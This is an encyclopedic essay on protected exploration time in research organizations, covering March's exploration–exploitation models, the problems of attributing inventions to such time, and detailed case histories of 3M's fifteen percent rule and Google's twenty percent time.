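# Protected exploration time and sabbaticals in research organizations

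## What protected exploration time is and how to judge it

Protected exploration time is paid working time in which employees choose their own projects and which managers may not routinely take back for other work. The manufacturer 3M is known for letting employees use 15 percent of their time this way, and Google for 20 percent. Many universities give professors sabbaticals, which are continuous leaves of some months from their normal duties. A laboratory can also set aside a fixed share of its budget, called a research reserve, for projects that its researchers propose. Management researchers mostly write about slack time, a wider term for any working time not committed to assigned tasks, whether or not it was planned.

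Supporters of protected exploration time argue that some valuable work would never win a manager's approval in advance. Critics answer that the time is expensive and that people spend it on pet projects. Deciding whether to offer it is harder for groups that work on AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, because many of their staff think there may be only a few years left to make useful findings.

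### Exploration and exploitation

The usual terms, "exploration" and "exploitation", come from the organization theorist James March. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) grouped search, experimentation, play and discovery under exploration, and refinement, efficiency and execution under exploitation. In a research organization, exploration is work on questions or methods whose value is unknown, done to find out whether they are worth pursuing. Exploitation is work that carries out or improves a direction already chosen. An organization that only explores puts effort into experiments but gets few of the benefits, because it drops ideas before it has become good at any of them. One that only exploits can become very good at a second-rate approach and never replace it.

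Exploration and exploitation need the same people and money, and March argued that ordinary learning shifts the split towards exploitation without anyone deciding to shift it. Exploitation produces results sooner and more reliably, and the people who did the work can see them. An organization that adjusts to its results will therefore do more exploitation and get better at it, which improves the results again. Suppose a laboratory's established method yields 10 useful results a month, and a new method would yield only 6 in its first month but 15 after a year of practice. The old method will look better at every monthly review, and each extra month of practice with it increases its lead.

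March based this on two small models rather than company data. In the first, reality consists of 30 facts, each with the value 1 or −1. Fifty individuals start with random beliefs about them, and the organization has an official "code" of beliefs, which starts blank. In each round, individuals adopt the code's beliefs with some probability, while the code moves towards the majority view of the individuals whose beliefs are more accurate than the code. Eventually everyone agrees, correctly or not. The code ended up most accurate when it was updated quickly but individuals were slow to adopt it, because only people who still disagree with the code can change it. March then let each fact flip with a probability of 2 percent per round. With a fixed membership, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then sank to chance. Replacing each member with a probability of 10 percent per round prevented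 this decline, even though the newcomers knew less on average.

His second model concerns competition. If an organization and N rivals each draw a performance from the same bell curve, each has a 1/(N + 1) chance of finishing first. Against a single rival, only average performance matters. As the number of rivals grows, the spread of an organization's results matters more, and with infinitely many rivals the average stops mattering. Exploration widens the spread, so it is most valuable to an organization that gains little from coming second.

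Neither model contains anything like a 15 percent rule or a figure for how much exploration is enough. Both give a reason to keep some people's beliefs different from the organization's, but slow induction of new staff or moderate turnover might do that just as well as free hours. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, conceded that the best mix of exploration and exploitation is hard to specify, and described the traps of exploring too little and too much. In the "success trap", growing competence crowds out exploration. In the "failure trap", an organization abandons each new idea before it has learned to use it, then tries another, which also fails. They pointed out that most new ideas are bad and that even good ones perform poorly at first. They thought the success trap was more common.

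They say organizations seem to be better at removing the penalty for failure than at offering enormous rewards for success. Reserved time is one way to remove that penalty. They also say researchers may undervalue exploration when they judge from their own careers, because major discoveries are so rare that most scientists never make one and come to underestimate their chances.

### The forms it takes

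Programs with similar names can differ a good deal in who chooses the work, how much uninterrupted time the researcher gets, who pays, and what the researcher owes at the end. The table gives the typical arrangement for each form, though individual programs depart from it.

| Form | Who chooses | Unbroken stretch | Who pays | What the researcher owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly fraction | The employee, within the firm's interests | Hours, or a day | Employer, through normal salary | Assigned work done on time; often nothing else |
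| Common free week | Employees, often in teams they form themselves | A day to a week or so | Employer, through normal salary | Usually something to show colleagues |
| Sabbatical | The person on leave, sometimes with approval of a plan | Months | Usually the employer, sometimes an outside grant | A return to normal duties; sometimes a report |
| Research reserve | Researchers propose, managers or reviewers select | As long as the project's funding lasts | The organization's central budget | Reports and results, as for other funded projects |

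Free choice nearly always has limits. *One size does not fit all* (Bertels, 2022) collects the terms of several company programs. W. L. Gore, the maker of Gore-Tex, gives all staff about 10 percent of the week to "dabble" if they meet their main commitments, and wants ideas that do more than copy existing products. Genentech, a biotechnology company, allowed up to 25 percent, but only for research scientists. Google's staff were to work on whatever they thought would most benefit Google. These programs offer bounded freedom, in which people choose problems and methods within a mission the organization has set.

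The length of each block of free time affects what people can attempt. *Slack Time and Innovation* (Agrawal, Catalini and colleagues, 2018) studied crowdfunding projects launched during university breaks and concluded that complex projects need continuous blocks of time and, where they depend on a team, free time that overlaps. A shared free week provides both, unlike a weekly fraction that each person schedules alone. But shared events can bring deadline pressure. At the software company Atlassian, staff have 24 hours to build and ship something. Bertels suggests that such concentrated events suit teams improving something that exists, and that unscheduled hours suit individuals exploring something new. This is plausible, but she mostly infers it from older research on time pressure and creativity, and her slides show a sample of only nine for the accompanying pilot survey.

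Free hours and money are poor substitutes for each other. A theorist may need only the hours, but an experimenter with a free Friday and no equipment budget can do little. Much of the older literature treated money as the purest form of slack. *Informal slack in organisations* (McDonald) found in interviews at a range of organizations that people involved in innovation also considered time and informal kinds of slack important. The source of the money also affects how well the time is protected. When free hours come out of a team's own capacity, the team's manager has a reason to reclaim them before every deadline. A central reserve weakens that reason, but it requires a selection process in which someone other than the researcher decides.

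Obligations at the end of the period also push researchers toward safer questions. A researcher who must present a working result on Friday will probably not pick the question most likely to fail. But without any obligation, the organization may never learn what the time produced.

### Four possible benefits

Organizations hope protected time will do at least four things: generate new ideas, build new skills, help staff recover from strain, and encourage them to stay. Advocates often conflate these goals, citing evidence for one to support a program designed for another.

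Most of the company stories are about new ideas, but output can rise without people having more of them. In an earlier version of their study, Agrawal and colleagues reported that the extra crowdfunding projects were better explained by people having time for the planning, administration and promotion that a launch requires than by the usual accounts of creativity. They did not rule out a benefit to creativity. Still, a laboratory that sees more prototypes after a free week may be seeing work on old ideas, which is useful, rather than an increase in new ones.

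Researchers can gain skills from a project that fails. Levinthal and March drew on earlier work arguing that research both produces knowledge and makes a firm better able to absorb what others discover. They also wrote that "by the time knowledge is needed, it is too late to gain it". If a researcher spends a month on an unfamiliar method and gets nowhere, a count of finished projects would treat that month as a loss, even though the researcher may recognize the method's importance two years later when somebody else makes it work.

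Recovery needs its own measure, and may need the opposite use of the time. Someone who spends a three-month leave sleeping, walking and reading novels may recover fully without producing any ideas, while someone who spends it finishing a book may come back as tired as before, even if the book is excellent. A 24-hour building contest is poorly suited to relieving exhaustion, even if it helps team spirit.

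The evidence on retention is thin. *Rhetorical or Genuine Slack Time?* (Bertels, 2024), a study of research and development organizations, named three outcomes of slack time that people can really use: a wider range of innovations, more motivated employees, and a signal that management trusts its staff. In Bertels's talk on the study, an engineering director says this freedom is why some colleagues have stayed for 30 years. That is one manager's opinion, with no comparison to firms that lack such a program. People may also stay because they value the promise of free time, even if they rarely take it. A program could therefore keep staff and produce no inventions, or the reverse.

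An average across all staff can hide differences between people, just as combining several benefits can hide differences between those benefits. *If You Cut Employees Some Slack, Will They Innovate?*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, tested a model on 427 employees of North American companies and found that people responded differently to slack depending on their expertise and on how innovative they considered themselves.

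### Why famous products prove little

The same article opens with the examples that nearly every discussion of the subject uses. 3M credits its rule with the Post-it note, and Google credits its own with Gmail, AdSense and Google Earth. These are the companies' own accounts, and the lists vary. Bertels's table lists Gmail, Google News and Orkut for Google, so only Gmail appears in both.

Even if every attribution were correct, the examples would still be weak evidence that the rules work, because of how they were selected. Krakovsky (2004) describes the argument of Jerker Denrell, then at Stanford's business school, who told his students that all successful executives brush their teeth. A habit common among successful companies doesn't explain their success until someone checks whether failed ones shared it. That is hard to check, since failed companies close and surviving ones drop the practices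 that did not work. Denrell's more serious example is risk. If a bold strategy makes 10 of 100 firms famous and ruins the other 90, while 100 cautious firms all do tolerably well, a writer who later studies only outstanding companies will find ten bold firms and recommend boldness.

This does not refute March. When many firms compete and only first place is rewarded, both the winners and the firms at the bottom will include many explorers, but people write books mostly about the winners.

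Reserved time has the same problem inside each firm. The history of the Post-it note is well known, but there is no such history of the projects employees dropped after three Fridays or the Fridays they spent catching up on assigned work. Bertels notes that some organizations gave up slack time altogether. These organizations seldom appear in the lists of examples.

Success may also lead to the rule, rather than the reverse. A firm that already employs inventive people, trusts them and makes good money can afford a rule of this kind and has staff who want one. It would probably have produced new products anyway. Bertels (2024), in *Beyond Just “Free Time”*, found that results depend on willing and able people who choose to join a program and on an organization that supports them. If that is right, a firm that adopts only the rule should not expect the same results.

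### Uptake, output and attribution

We can compare the cases by asking how much of the promised time people used, what all of that time produced, including failures, and how much of that output would have happened anyway.

Uptake is the first thing to check, because a rule that nobody uses cannot have caused anything. Bertels calls slack time "rhetorical" when it exists in policy but overcommitted employees cannot take it. Overcommitment was widespread among the people she interviewed; one scientist compared colleagues to waiters with overloaded trays and said that "the food is sloping off the trays as it is". An observer may mistake a quiet week for free time when it only makes up for an overloaded one. When a firm adds a 15 percent rule to a full workload, staff mostly have to work longer hours to use it. Bertels recommends planning roles at less than 100 percent of capacity, paying for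 the difference, and shielding people from urgent requests, for instance with an on-call rota.

Judging protected exploration time requires comparing its output with the time researchers actually spend on it. If a company promises 1,000 researchers 15 percent of their time, that is 150 person-years of work each year, or 3,000 over two decades. If researchers use only a fifth of that time, the real total is 600, and the return from a single celebrated product is five times as high per person-year. Someone who knows only the product and the official percentage cannot tell which total applies.

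Attribution is the claim that a result came from protected time and would have come later, or not at all, without it. It is the hardest of the three to establish. The inventor might have done the work in the evenings anyway, or talked a manager into funding it. The idea may have begun in protected time but needed years of assigned work before it had any value. Attribution also has to account for the work that the protected hours displaced. If the same 600 person-years of assigned work would have produced two comparable products, the company ended up with one fewer because of the rule.

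Comparisons between firms do not settle this, since a company that is doing well tends to have both spare time and new products. A better test would be a change in free time unrelated to a firm's success, such as a program offered to some teams by lottery. Agrawal and colleagues report in their review of earlier research that most studies looked at spare money instead of spare time, and that few used a change of this kind. In some of the research they cite, innovation rises with spare resources up to a point and then falls, but a laboratory cannot use that pattern across firms to predict what its own next free day would produce. The available evidence for most well-known programs is weaker still, consisting of company histories and the recollections of people whose projects succeeded.

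## 3M's fifteen percent rule

Few companies have kept a program like this for as long as 3M, and Google later adopted the same idea in its 20 percent time. Most accounts of how the rule works come from 3M or from people who spent their careers there, and they trace the rule to an employee who ignored an order.

### Masking tape and McKnight's principles

Richard Drew joined 3M as a laboratory technician in 1921, when the company mainly made sandpaper (3M, 2007). The rest of this account comes from 3M's centenary history (3M, 2002). Drew was taking samples of waterproof sandpaper to a car-painting shop when he heard the painters swearing. Two-tone cars were in fashion, and the plaster tape used to paint them either pulled the paint off or left adhesive behind. Drew promised the painters a better tape. After he had experimented for some weeks, the executive William McKnight told him to stop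 and go back to improving the sandpaper. Drew carried on anyway, and 3M brought out his masking tape in 1925.

Drew had no protected time, but access to a laboratory and a tolerant employer were enough. McKnight and Richard Carlton, who led 3M's research, later accepted that technical staff could disagree with management and try things on their own, which employees called "bootlegging". Les Krogh, a later head of research and development, was among those who said that the 15 percent rule grew out of Drew's refusal. Smithsonian Magazine's *How the Invention of Scotch Tape Led to a Revolution* gives the same origin.

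The number itself is harder to date. People probably attached it later to McKnight's management philosophy, which dates from 1948. Market Realist's *How the 15% Rule Became a Stepping Stone for 3M’s Innovation* (2016) gives that year for his management principles, and MIT Sloan Management Review gives it for 3M's decision to allow the 15 percent. But in the principles, as 3M quotes them on its careers website, McKnight did not mention a percentage or promise any hours. He told managers to hire good people and leave them alone, to delegate, and not to criticize mistakes so harshly that they killed initiative. 3M's centenary history dates one of his remarks on delegation to 1944 and treats the 15 percent rule as something that grew out of Drew's example.

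### Permission more than time

3M describes the rule as informal. Its *How to enable innovation in the workplace* calls it "an unwritten rule" for researchers. The company's centenary history discusses it under the heading "The Rule That Isn't" and says it applies to technical employees. *3M Corporation*, a Tuck School of Business teaching case from the same year as the history, says "many employees" can use up to 15 percent of the week without telling a manager what they are working on.

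3M's current descriptions are broader and stricter. According to its careers website, employees in all areas can take part, but they have to coordinate with their manager so that their daily duties still get done. In July 2026, 3M's sustainability website still advertised the "15% Culture" for projects that support the company's business objectives. 3M may have changed the policy or only its wording. In either case, an employee who has to clear the time with a manager has less protection than one who can keep the project secret.

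It is also unclear how much of the time 3M paid for. Fifteen percent of a 40-hour week is six hours, or 72 minutes a day. A caption in the centenary history equates this to two coffee breaks plus lunch. Roger Appeldorn, a retired 3M scientist, remembered someone asking at a staff meeting whether he could pursue an idea unrelated to his current business. The vice president of research and development replied that staff could use the laboratory and its equipment on their "own time". Krogh used to tell skeptics from other companies that 3M staff would still meet their deadlines, taking their 15 percent on weekends if they had to.

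According to 3M, the engineer Len Volin used his 15 percent time to develop a machine that slits adhesive tape as it comes off the production line. He made the first model from his child's Tinkertoys and built the first working prototype in the hallway of a house he was still constructing, using his own shop vacuum. Because he used his own space and equipment, 3M spent less on development. 3M eventually installed seven of the machines, and Volin estimated that each saved $1 million a year.

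3M's rule therefore only partly counts as protected exploration time. It gave people permission to explore and the use of the company's equipment more dependably than it gave them time.

3M does not appear to have published figures on how much staff used the rule. It would have had trouble collecting them, since the rule was unwritten and staff did not have to report their projects. Hindo (2007), in *At 3M, A Struggle Between Efficiency And Creativity*, put 3M's spending on research and development at a little over $1 billion a year in the early 2000s. The rule would have cost about $150 million a year if every researcher had used the full allowance in working hours and costs were proportional to hours, but very little if most of them worked on their projects at weekends.

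### The Post-it note, year by year

The Post-it note began in 1968 with assigned work. *Spencer Silver and Arthur Fry* (Flavell-While) describes a team of five chemists whom 3M had asked to develop stronger adhesives for the aerospace industry. One of them, Spencer Silver, added more than the recommended amount of a reactant and got tiny spheres that stuck lightly to a surface and peeled off again. According to the University of Colorado's *Origins* (2013), Silver told an interviewer that developing new adhesives was part of his job and that his group had wanted bigger, stronger and tougher ones. The encyclopedia article *Self-Adhesive Note* places the work in a four-year company program called "Polymers for Adhesives".

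For the next five years Silver looked for a use for his adhesive. He coated a bulletin board with it so that paper would stick without pins, but the idea didn't catch on, and 3M moved him to other projects. He kept talking about the adhesive at the company's internal technical seminars. The rule permitted this kind of unassigned work, though the published accounts do not say that he used 15 percent time for it.

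In 1973 Art Fry, who had been to one of Silver's seminars, kept losing his place while singing in his church choir because his paper bookmarks fell out of the hymnal. He thought of Silver's adhesive and ordered a sample the next day. Flavell-While writes that the 15 percent allowance let Fry try the adhesive during working hours, and according to 3M's history, he used that time for months afterwards to solve technical and manufacturing problems. His boss, Bob Molenda, also found him extra time and money. A sticky bookmark was fairly close to Fry's regular job, which was developing new products for the tape division.

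The bookmark became a note when Fry wrote a question on a piece of it and stuck it to a report, and his supervisor wrote the answer on the same slip. Mass-producing the notes was much harder. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Post-it Notes* says the adhesive often came off on whatever the note touched, until two colleagues, Henry Courtney and Roger Merrill, found a way to fix it to one sheet. 3M also had no machine that could coat paper precisely enough, and designing one took several years. Fry said that profits from Scotch Magic Tape supported this work, so by then the project relied on the division's money as well as his spare hours.

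The Post-it Note also needed people to defend it, because market research had predicted small sales and managers doubted that anyone would pay for it. Geoff Nicholson, Fry's technical director, made sure that the secretaries of senior executives got free pads, and soon the executives were borrowing them. Fry logged how many pads people at 3M used and found that each person went through 7 to 20 a year, compared with one roll of Magic Tape.

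In 1977 3M tested the product in several cities under the name Press n' Peel, and customers were lukewarm. Joe Ramey, a new division vice president, went with Nicholson to one of the test cities and found that people had to use the notes to understand them, because advertisements and brochures could not explain them. Giving away samples was expensive, and Ramey went around the usual approval process to get the money directly from Lew Lehr, the chief executive. In 1978 3M staff handed out samples all over Boise, Idaho, and about 90 percent of the people who tried the notes said they would buy them. (In Lienhard's version, marketers gave pads away in Richmond first.) 3M launched the Post-it note across the United States in April 1980. By 1995 industry analysts put sales at $500 million.

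Twelve years passed between the invention of the adhesive and the national launch, and in the accounts, 15 percent time appears only from 1973, when Fry began his experiments. It may still have mattered a good deal then. Fry could start the day after he had the idea, with nothing to show anyone, and a manager who wanted a sales forecast first would probably have turned him down. But he might have managed without the rule, since he had a sympathetic boss and a job in product development, and Drew had once made a tape under worse conditions. Fry was also not the first at 3M to think of a similar product. Years earlier, in a laboratory that Drew ran, Ray Hunder had experimented with a memo pad that had adhesive along its edge.

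3M goes too far in claiming that the rule produced the Post-it note. It is fairer to say that the rule made it easier for Fry to start the second half of the project, after a first half of ordinary research, and he would quite possibly have found another way to begin. The seminars deserve at least as much credit, because Fry learned about the adhesive through them. All of this rests on stories that people told after the product had become famous, many of them in 3M's own publications.

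### Seed money, forums and sales targets

The Tuck case describes how an employee could seek money for a promising idea developed in his free hours. He first asked the manager of his own business unit, and if refused, he could try any other unit in the company. If they all said no, he could apply to headquarters for a Genesis Grant of up to $50,000 to pay for research, development or test marketing. 3M made about 90 of these awards a year, for a total of at most $4.5 million, a tiny fraction of its research budget. An inventor who got funding then had to recruit a team of volunteers, who were guaranteed their old jobs back if the venture failed.

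These alternatives mattered because an employee's own manager could still be an obstacle. The engineer Bob Vytlacil thought of a tape-slitting device after playing with an old fishing reel. He raised money for it from several divisions, although his boss told him to turn to more promising work or lose his job, and a 15 percent rule alone would not have protected him. Ramey, who had also rescued the Post-it note, eventually agreed to back the device.

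Such overlapping support makes it hard to credit any one arrangement. 3M lists multilayer optical film, a coating for liquid-crystal displays, among the achievements of its 15 percent culture. Its centenary history reports that two Genesis Grants funded the same film. Both accounts can be true, but either one alone oversimplifies how the film was supported.

The Technical Forum, which 3M founded in 1951, gave its scientists a way to hear about each other's work. Membership was voluntary. Chapters brought together people from different divisions who shared a discipline, such as polymer chemistry, and business units presented problems they could not solve. The forum still exists, and 3M's *Our employees* describes it as self-directed and self-organized. 3M also has a dual career ladder, so researchers can rise as far as managers without managing anyone.

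By the time of the Tuck case, 3M required 30 percent of each business unit's revenue to come from products introduced in the previous four years, and managers' bonuses depended on meeting that target. This gave managers a reason to welcome other people's side projects. Like any target of this kind, it also gave them a reason to replace a good old product with a slightly different new one.

Drew's laboratory took a different approach. McKnight had noticed that Drew was unhappy in the growing tape business and let him set up a small group of people who did not fit in elsewhere, with considerable resources and freedom. Fry estimated that technologies from this group accounted for 20 percent of 3M's sales in 2000. This is one admirer's estimate, but if it is even roughly right, letting a few unusual people spend nearly all of their time exploring may have done more for 3M than giving everyone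 a few hours to do so.

### Six Sigma and the decline in new products

James McNerney joined 3M from General Electric as chief executive at the end of 2000, the first outsider to run the company. Profits had been erratic, and the share price had moved by less than 1 percent between September 1997 and September 2000. He cut 8,000 jobs, about 11 percent of the workforce, and made the whole company adopt Six Sigma, a set of statistical methods for reducing defects and variation in a process. Parts of 3M were already using it (Feyder, 2001, *3M to use favorite GE quality program*). Operating margins rose from 17 percent in 2001 to 23 percent in 2005.

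Hindo found that Six Sigma brought paperwork and quotas to the laboratories. Steven Boyd, a researcher, had to fill in a "red book" a couple of months into a project, with scores of pages on market size, commercial uses and manufacturing. Larry Wendling, the vice president in charge of research, said that some people invented Six Sigma projects just to meet their quota. Former staff said that predictable work pushed out more speculative research, and Michael Mucci said that nothing like a Post-it note could emerge from the new system. Boyd and Mucci had reasons to be bitter, because 3M had eliminated Boyd's job and Mucci had lost his and was suing the company. Wendling had less reason to exaggerate, because he still worked there.

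McNerney left for Boeing in 2005. By 2007 a quarter of 3M's sales came from products less than five years old, down from the third or more on which the company had prided itself. Fry blamed Six Sigma. He thought 3M needed 5,000 to 6,000 raw ideas to find one successful business, and that a system built to cut waste would tend to eliminate most of them. Hindo also cites Mary Benner and Michael Tushman's study of 20 years of patents from paint and photography companies. After those companies began quality drives, a much larger share of their patents built mainly on earlier work. This finding supports Fry's explanation, but it comes from other industries and cannot show what happened at 3M.

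New products' share of 3M's sales fell from a third to a quarter, but their sales in dollars barely changed while the rest of the company grew. The Tuck case gives about $5.6 billion of sales from recent products in 2000, out of $16.7 billion. A quarter of the nearly $23 billion that 3M sold in 2006 is about $5.7 billion. The 2000 figure covers only four years of launches and the later one covers five, so on an equal count sales of new products probably did fall, but this looks more like stagnation than collapse.

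Six Sigma is only one possible cause of that. McNerney also held research spending roughly flat from 2001 to 2005 while sales rose, and the job cuts removed experienced people such as Boyd. Also, if products take as long as the Post-it note did, some launches were missing in 2007 because nobody had pursued the ideas in the 1990s, and part of any damage McNerney did would have appeared only after 2007.

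George Buckley, his successor, freed research scientists from their Six Sigma objectives and raised research spending. 3M (2007) reported in its staff newspaper that investment in research and development had grown by 11 percent in 2006, and Hindo put the planned increase for 2007 at 20 percent, to $1.5 billion. Buckley told staff that sales of the ten biggest recent launches had risen by 45 percent between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007. He loosened the controls and increased the budget at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the sales figures which change helped.

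The episode also provides little evidence about the 15 percent rule itself. Hindo does not report that McNerney abolished it, and nobody seems to have measured how much free time people took before, during or after his years in charge. 3M certainly changed how it treated ideas once they needed money or approval, as every 15 percent project eventually did.

### The rule in 2025 and 2026

3M has shrunk after layoffs and the separation of its health care business, Solventum. In October 2025, the Star Tribune's *3M still has reshaping to do, but don’t expect a ‘big bang’* described "years of declining innovation" that the company had begun to reverse under Bill Brown, another chief executive hired from outside. The 15 percent rule remained company policy, at least officially, throughout those years.

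In its 2026 letter to shareholders, 3M reported 284 product launches in 2025, nearly 70 percent more than in 2024 and well above its target of 215. Sales of products from the past five years grew by 23 percent. Brown has promised 1,000 launches by the end of 2027. Pressure from the top to meet these targets is a more obvious explanation for the recovery than the fifteen percent rule, which was already in place during the decline. Some of the new products may well have started in the time set aside by the rule, though.

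## Google's twenty percent time

In their 2004 *Founders' IPO Letter*, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, described their own version of 3M's rule to investors. They wrote that they encouraged employees, "in addition to their regular projects", to spend 20 percent of their time "working on what they think will most benefit Google". They gave two examples of products that had begun this way: Google News and AdSense for content, which places relevant advertisements on other people's websites.

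The phrase "in addition to" can mean that the 20 percent was part of the normal working week or that it was extra time. Google's staff were still arguing about this a decade later.

The passage is from the letter's section on risk. Page and Brin said they would fund projects with a 10 percent chance of earning a billion dollars, and admitted that most risky projects fizzle. They also expected to spend the vast majority of Google's resources on improving search and advertising, and thought this would happen by itself because most employees "naturally gravitate toward incremental improvements". The founders offered this drift to investors as reassurance, though March had described it as a danger.

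### Starting a project

*Thoughts on Google's 20% time*, by Berkun, points out that Google did not track its engineers' hours, so it could neither enforce the 20 percent nor know how much time people took. He thought individuals did more than managers to protect the time. Marissa Mayer, then the vice president for search products, said in a May 2006 talk at Stanford (*License to Pursue Dreams*, Stanford eCorner, 2006) that few people set aside every Friday. More often they used evenings and weekends, or worked on their main project for a few months and then left it for a few weeks. Saving up the time gave them longer unbroken stretches than a free day each week would have.

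*The Google Way* (Mediratta and Bick, 2007) reports that an engineer with an idea for a product usually found a few like-minded colleagues and started writing code. Mayer gave an interviewer a similar account in *Google at 10* (Eckoff, 2008), saying that a couple of people generally built the prototype, sometimes as volunteers. Google then tried to put the prototype on Google Labs, its public site for experiments, as soon as possible, and added staff if users liked it.

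Engineers could do a lot without a budget because the expensive parts already existed. prostoalex's *Software Development Practices At Google*, a post summarizing an account by the engineer Joe Beda, noted that all Google engineers had access to the company's code and were encouraged to reuse it. Years later, a self-described Google engineer replying to Quartz's *Google’s “20% time,” which brought you Gmail and AdSense* wrote that the rule really meant access to Google's computing infrastructure for experiments, in a comment quoted by InfoQ's *How Googlers Use Their 20% Time* (2013). A Google programmer could show colleagues a working service within days, whereas 3M had needed several years to design a machine that could coat its sticky notes.

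Changing how the company worked took more persuasion. Bharat Mediratta used his 20 percent time to start a group that wanted developers to write automated tests along with their code. Groups like this, called "grouplets", had no authority and almost no budget. His met every couple of weeks, built tools, gave talks, added testing to the training of new employees and posted one-page lessons in toilet stalls. Mediratta credits the members' pooled time with making developer testing common at Google, a result that a list of products would leave out.

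### Where the famous products came from

Gmail is on nearly every list of products from 20 percent time, but it is probably the weakest example. Mediratta included it in 2007, as Quartz did in 2013. But its creator, Paul Buchheit, told McCracken for *How Gmail Happened* (2014) that it was "an official charge" from the beginning. In an interview with Kuria, he said that Page assigned him the project because he was interested in email. He had tried to build a web-based email service in 1996, before he joined Google. Page and Brin praised Gmail in their 2004 letter but did not give it as an example of 20 percent time.

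Buchheit began in August 2001 and wrote the first version in a day by applying the search code from his previous project to his own email. Another engineer, Sanjeev Singh, joined him after a month or two, and about a dozen people were working on Gmail when it launched in April 2004. Many colleagues thought it was a bad idea, but the founders supported it throughout. Page's instruction was so vague ("some kind of email something", as Buchheit recalls it) that Buchheit had great freedom in how he carried it out, which may be why people remember Gmail as his own project. By his account, though, Gmail began as an assignment and did not come from the 20 percent rule.

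AdSense grew out of Gmail, and its origin is harder to classify. Buchheit (2009), in *Communicating with code*, recalls that people at Google had long discussed matching advertisements to the content of any web page. Most of them thought this would require sophisticated artificial intelligence and that nobody would click on the advertisements. Google had decided not to staff the project. But Gmail needed a source of income, and Singh kept bringing the idea up. Buchheit was skeptical but tried it as an experiment. In a few hours, he adapted a pornography detector that he and a colleague had written to pick the most relevant advertisement, and connected it to the Gmail prototype. He then released it to about 100 colleagues.

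The next day some of them were appalled, but others noticed that the advertisements were often relevant. Google made the project a top priority and formed a team, which used none of Buchheit's code and had a public test version running within about six months.

The founders' claim that someone prototyped AdSense in 20 percent time is only loosely true. *Founders at Work*, a book of interviews, describes the prototype as part of Buchheit's work on Gmail. Nobody had approved the experiment, and without it the idea might have gone untested for years. But almost any engineer whose manager is not watching closely can find a few hours for an experiment within an assigned project. Buchheit concluded that the rule's value comes from the "license" to work on things that seem unimportant, and hardly at all from the time.

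Google News has a better claim to have come from twenty percent time. Krishna Bharat, who had helped start Google's research group, was at a conference in New Orleans on September 11, 2001, and was stranded when flights stopped. He spent the time following the news and talking to other researchers about better ways to find it. In Nisenholtz's *Krishna Bharat*, he explains that he wanted a program that would gather articles on the same event from many publishers. He had a prototype by November, and Google launched the public site in September 2002.

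Bharat began the project himself, and the founders named it as a 20 percent project within three years. When he told the story to Babu (2004), though, he did not mention the rule. The project was also close to his job. He had worked on web search for years, and Google's existing news search was poor. A search for "Bush" returned old articles or those that repeated the name most often. His way of grouping stories solved that problem too, and Google was using it in news search by January 2002. He had also built a personalized online newspaper as a graduate student. Mayer had already been talking to Page about a news product, so Google might well have built one without the rule, though perhaps later and in a different form.

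Google Suggest, which offers ways to complete a search as the user types, is the best-documented case of the four. Its creator, Gibbs, described its origins when it launched in December 2004, not from memory years later. He wrote in *I've got a suggestion* (2004) that he had been building it alone for a few months in his 20 percent time. His regular job, on the systems that ran Google's data centers, had little to do with search suggestions. According to Alexander's *The original story of Google Search autocomplete*, 20 percent time was also one of the things that drew Gibbs to Google, so the rule may have helped recruit him as well.

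Even in this case, it is hard to identify the protected hours. Gibbs worked on Suggest during the shuttle ride from San Francisco, where the internet connection was too slow for his regular job. Schmidt and Rosenberg, in *How Google Works*, say he built the prototype in his "spare time". SitePoint's *Google Launches Search Engine Suggestions* reports that Google took almost four more years after the first launch to bring the feature to its main page, because of concerns about quality.

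Less famous projects may fit the rule better. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Matt Cutts Defends Google's 20% Time* (2013) quotes Cutts, a manager at Google, as saying that Avichal Garg built up Google Transit, which provides public transport directions, in his 20 percent time while working on the team fighting web spam. Cutts also pointed to the open data format that came out of the project and that transit authorities later used. Transit directions were well outside Garg's assignment, but the claim comes from a colleague who was defending the policy.

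### Half of all launches

The best-known statistic about 20 percent time comes from Mayer's Stanford talk. People often asked her whether Google was giving away a fifth of its productivity, so she went through Google's launches from the second half of 2005 and tried to determine which had come from 20 percent time. She found that half had. Since people supposedly spent only a fifth of their time on such projects, she concluded that the projects produced two and a half times the expected output.

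Others at Google repeated the result in looser forms. Mayer told Eckoff that the share was "over 50%" of products and features. Fortune (2011) reported her saying that about half of Google's product launches originated in 20 percent time, as though this were generally true. By then, Google had grown from about 1,900 employees in 2004 to 29,000. The same year, a caption in Wojcicki's *The Eight Pillars of Innovation* applied the figure to Google's "core initiatives", which sound much more important than products and features from a six-month period.

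Mayer did the sorting herself and described no rule for doubtful cases such as Gmail and AdSense. Someone who counts those two as 20 percent projects will get a much higher share than someone who follows Buchheit's account. Counting launches also gives a small new feature the same weight as a product with millions of users.

Mayer got the factor of two and a half by dividing 50 percent by 20 percent, which also assumes that staff used exactly a fifth of their time and that the projects needed no other work. But she had just told her audience that the time was "not nearly as principled" as 20 percent, and AdSense, for example, took a few hours of unapproved work followed by months of work by an assigned team.

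Suppose Google's engineers worked 1,000 person-months in those six months and launched 100 things, half of which began as side projects. If the side projects took only 200 person-months, each of those launches took an average of four, compared with 16 for a launch from assigned work. But if assigned teams spent 300 of the remaining 800 person-months finishing the side projects, both kinds of launch took an average of ten. Mayer's count is compatible with both cases, so it cannot show that free hours were more productive than assigned ones. It is still decent evidence that many ideas at Google in 2005 came from engineers rather than from their managers.

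### How many people used it

In August 2013, Quartz declared 20 percent time "as good as dead", relying mainly on one anonymous former employee. According to this source, Google had begun to require a manager's approval, and senior management had then discouraged managers from giving it. Google also measured each team's productivity and judged managers by the results. It set the expected level as if everyone spent all their time on their main job, so a manager who let an engineer take a day a week would look worse than one who refused.

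Quartz connected this to Page, who had become chief executive in April 2011 and promised to put "more wood behind fewer arrows". He closed Google Labs, which had given side projects a way to reach the public, and Google moved its more ambitious experiments to a separate laboratory, Google X.

Google replied that 20 percent time was still part of its culture. Several people who said they were Google engineers also objected online, and InfoQ collected their comments but could not confirm their identities. They said engineers needed no approval. One said a manager could ask an engineer to postpone the time for up to a quarter, after which the engineer could use the accumulated time. Another said he had spent three years turning his 20 percent project into a product, with no pressure from managers to stop.

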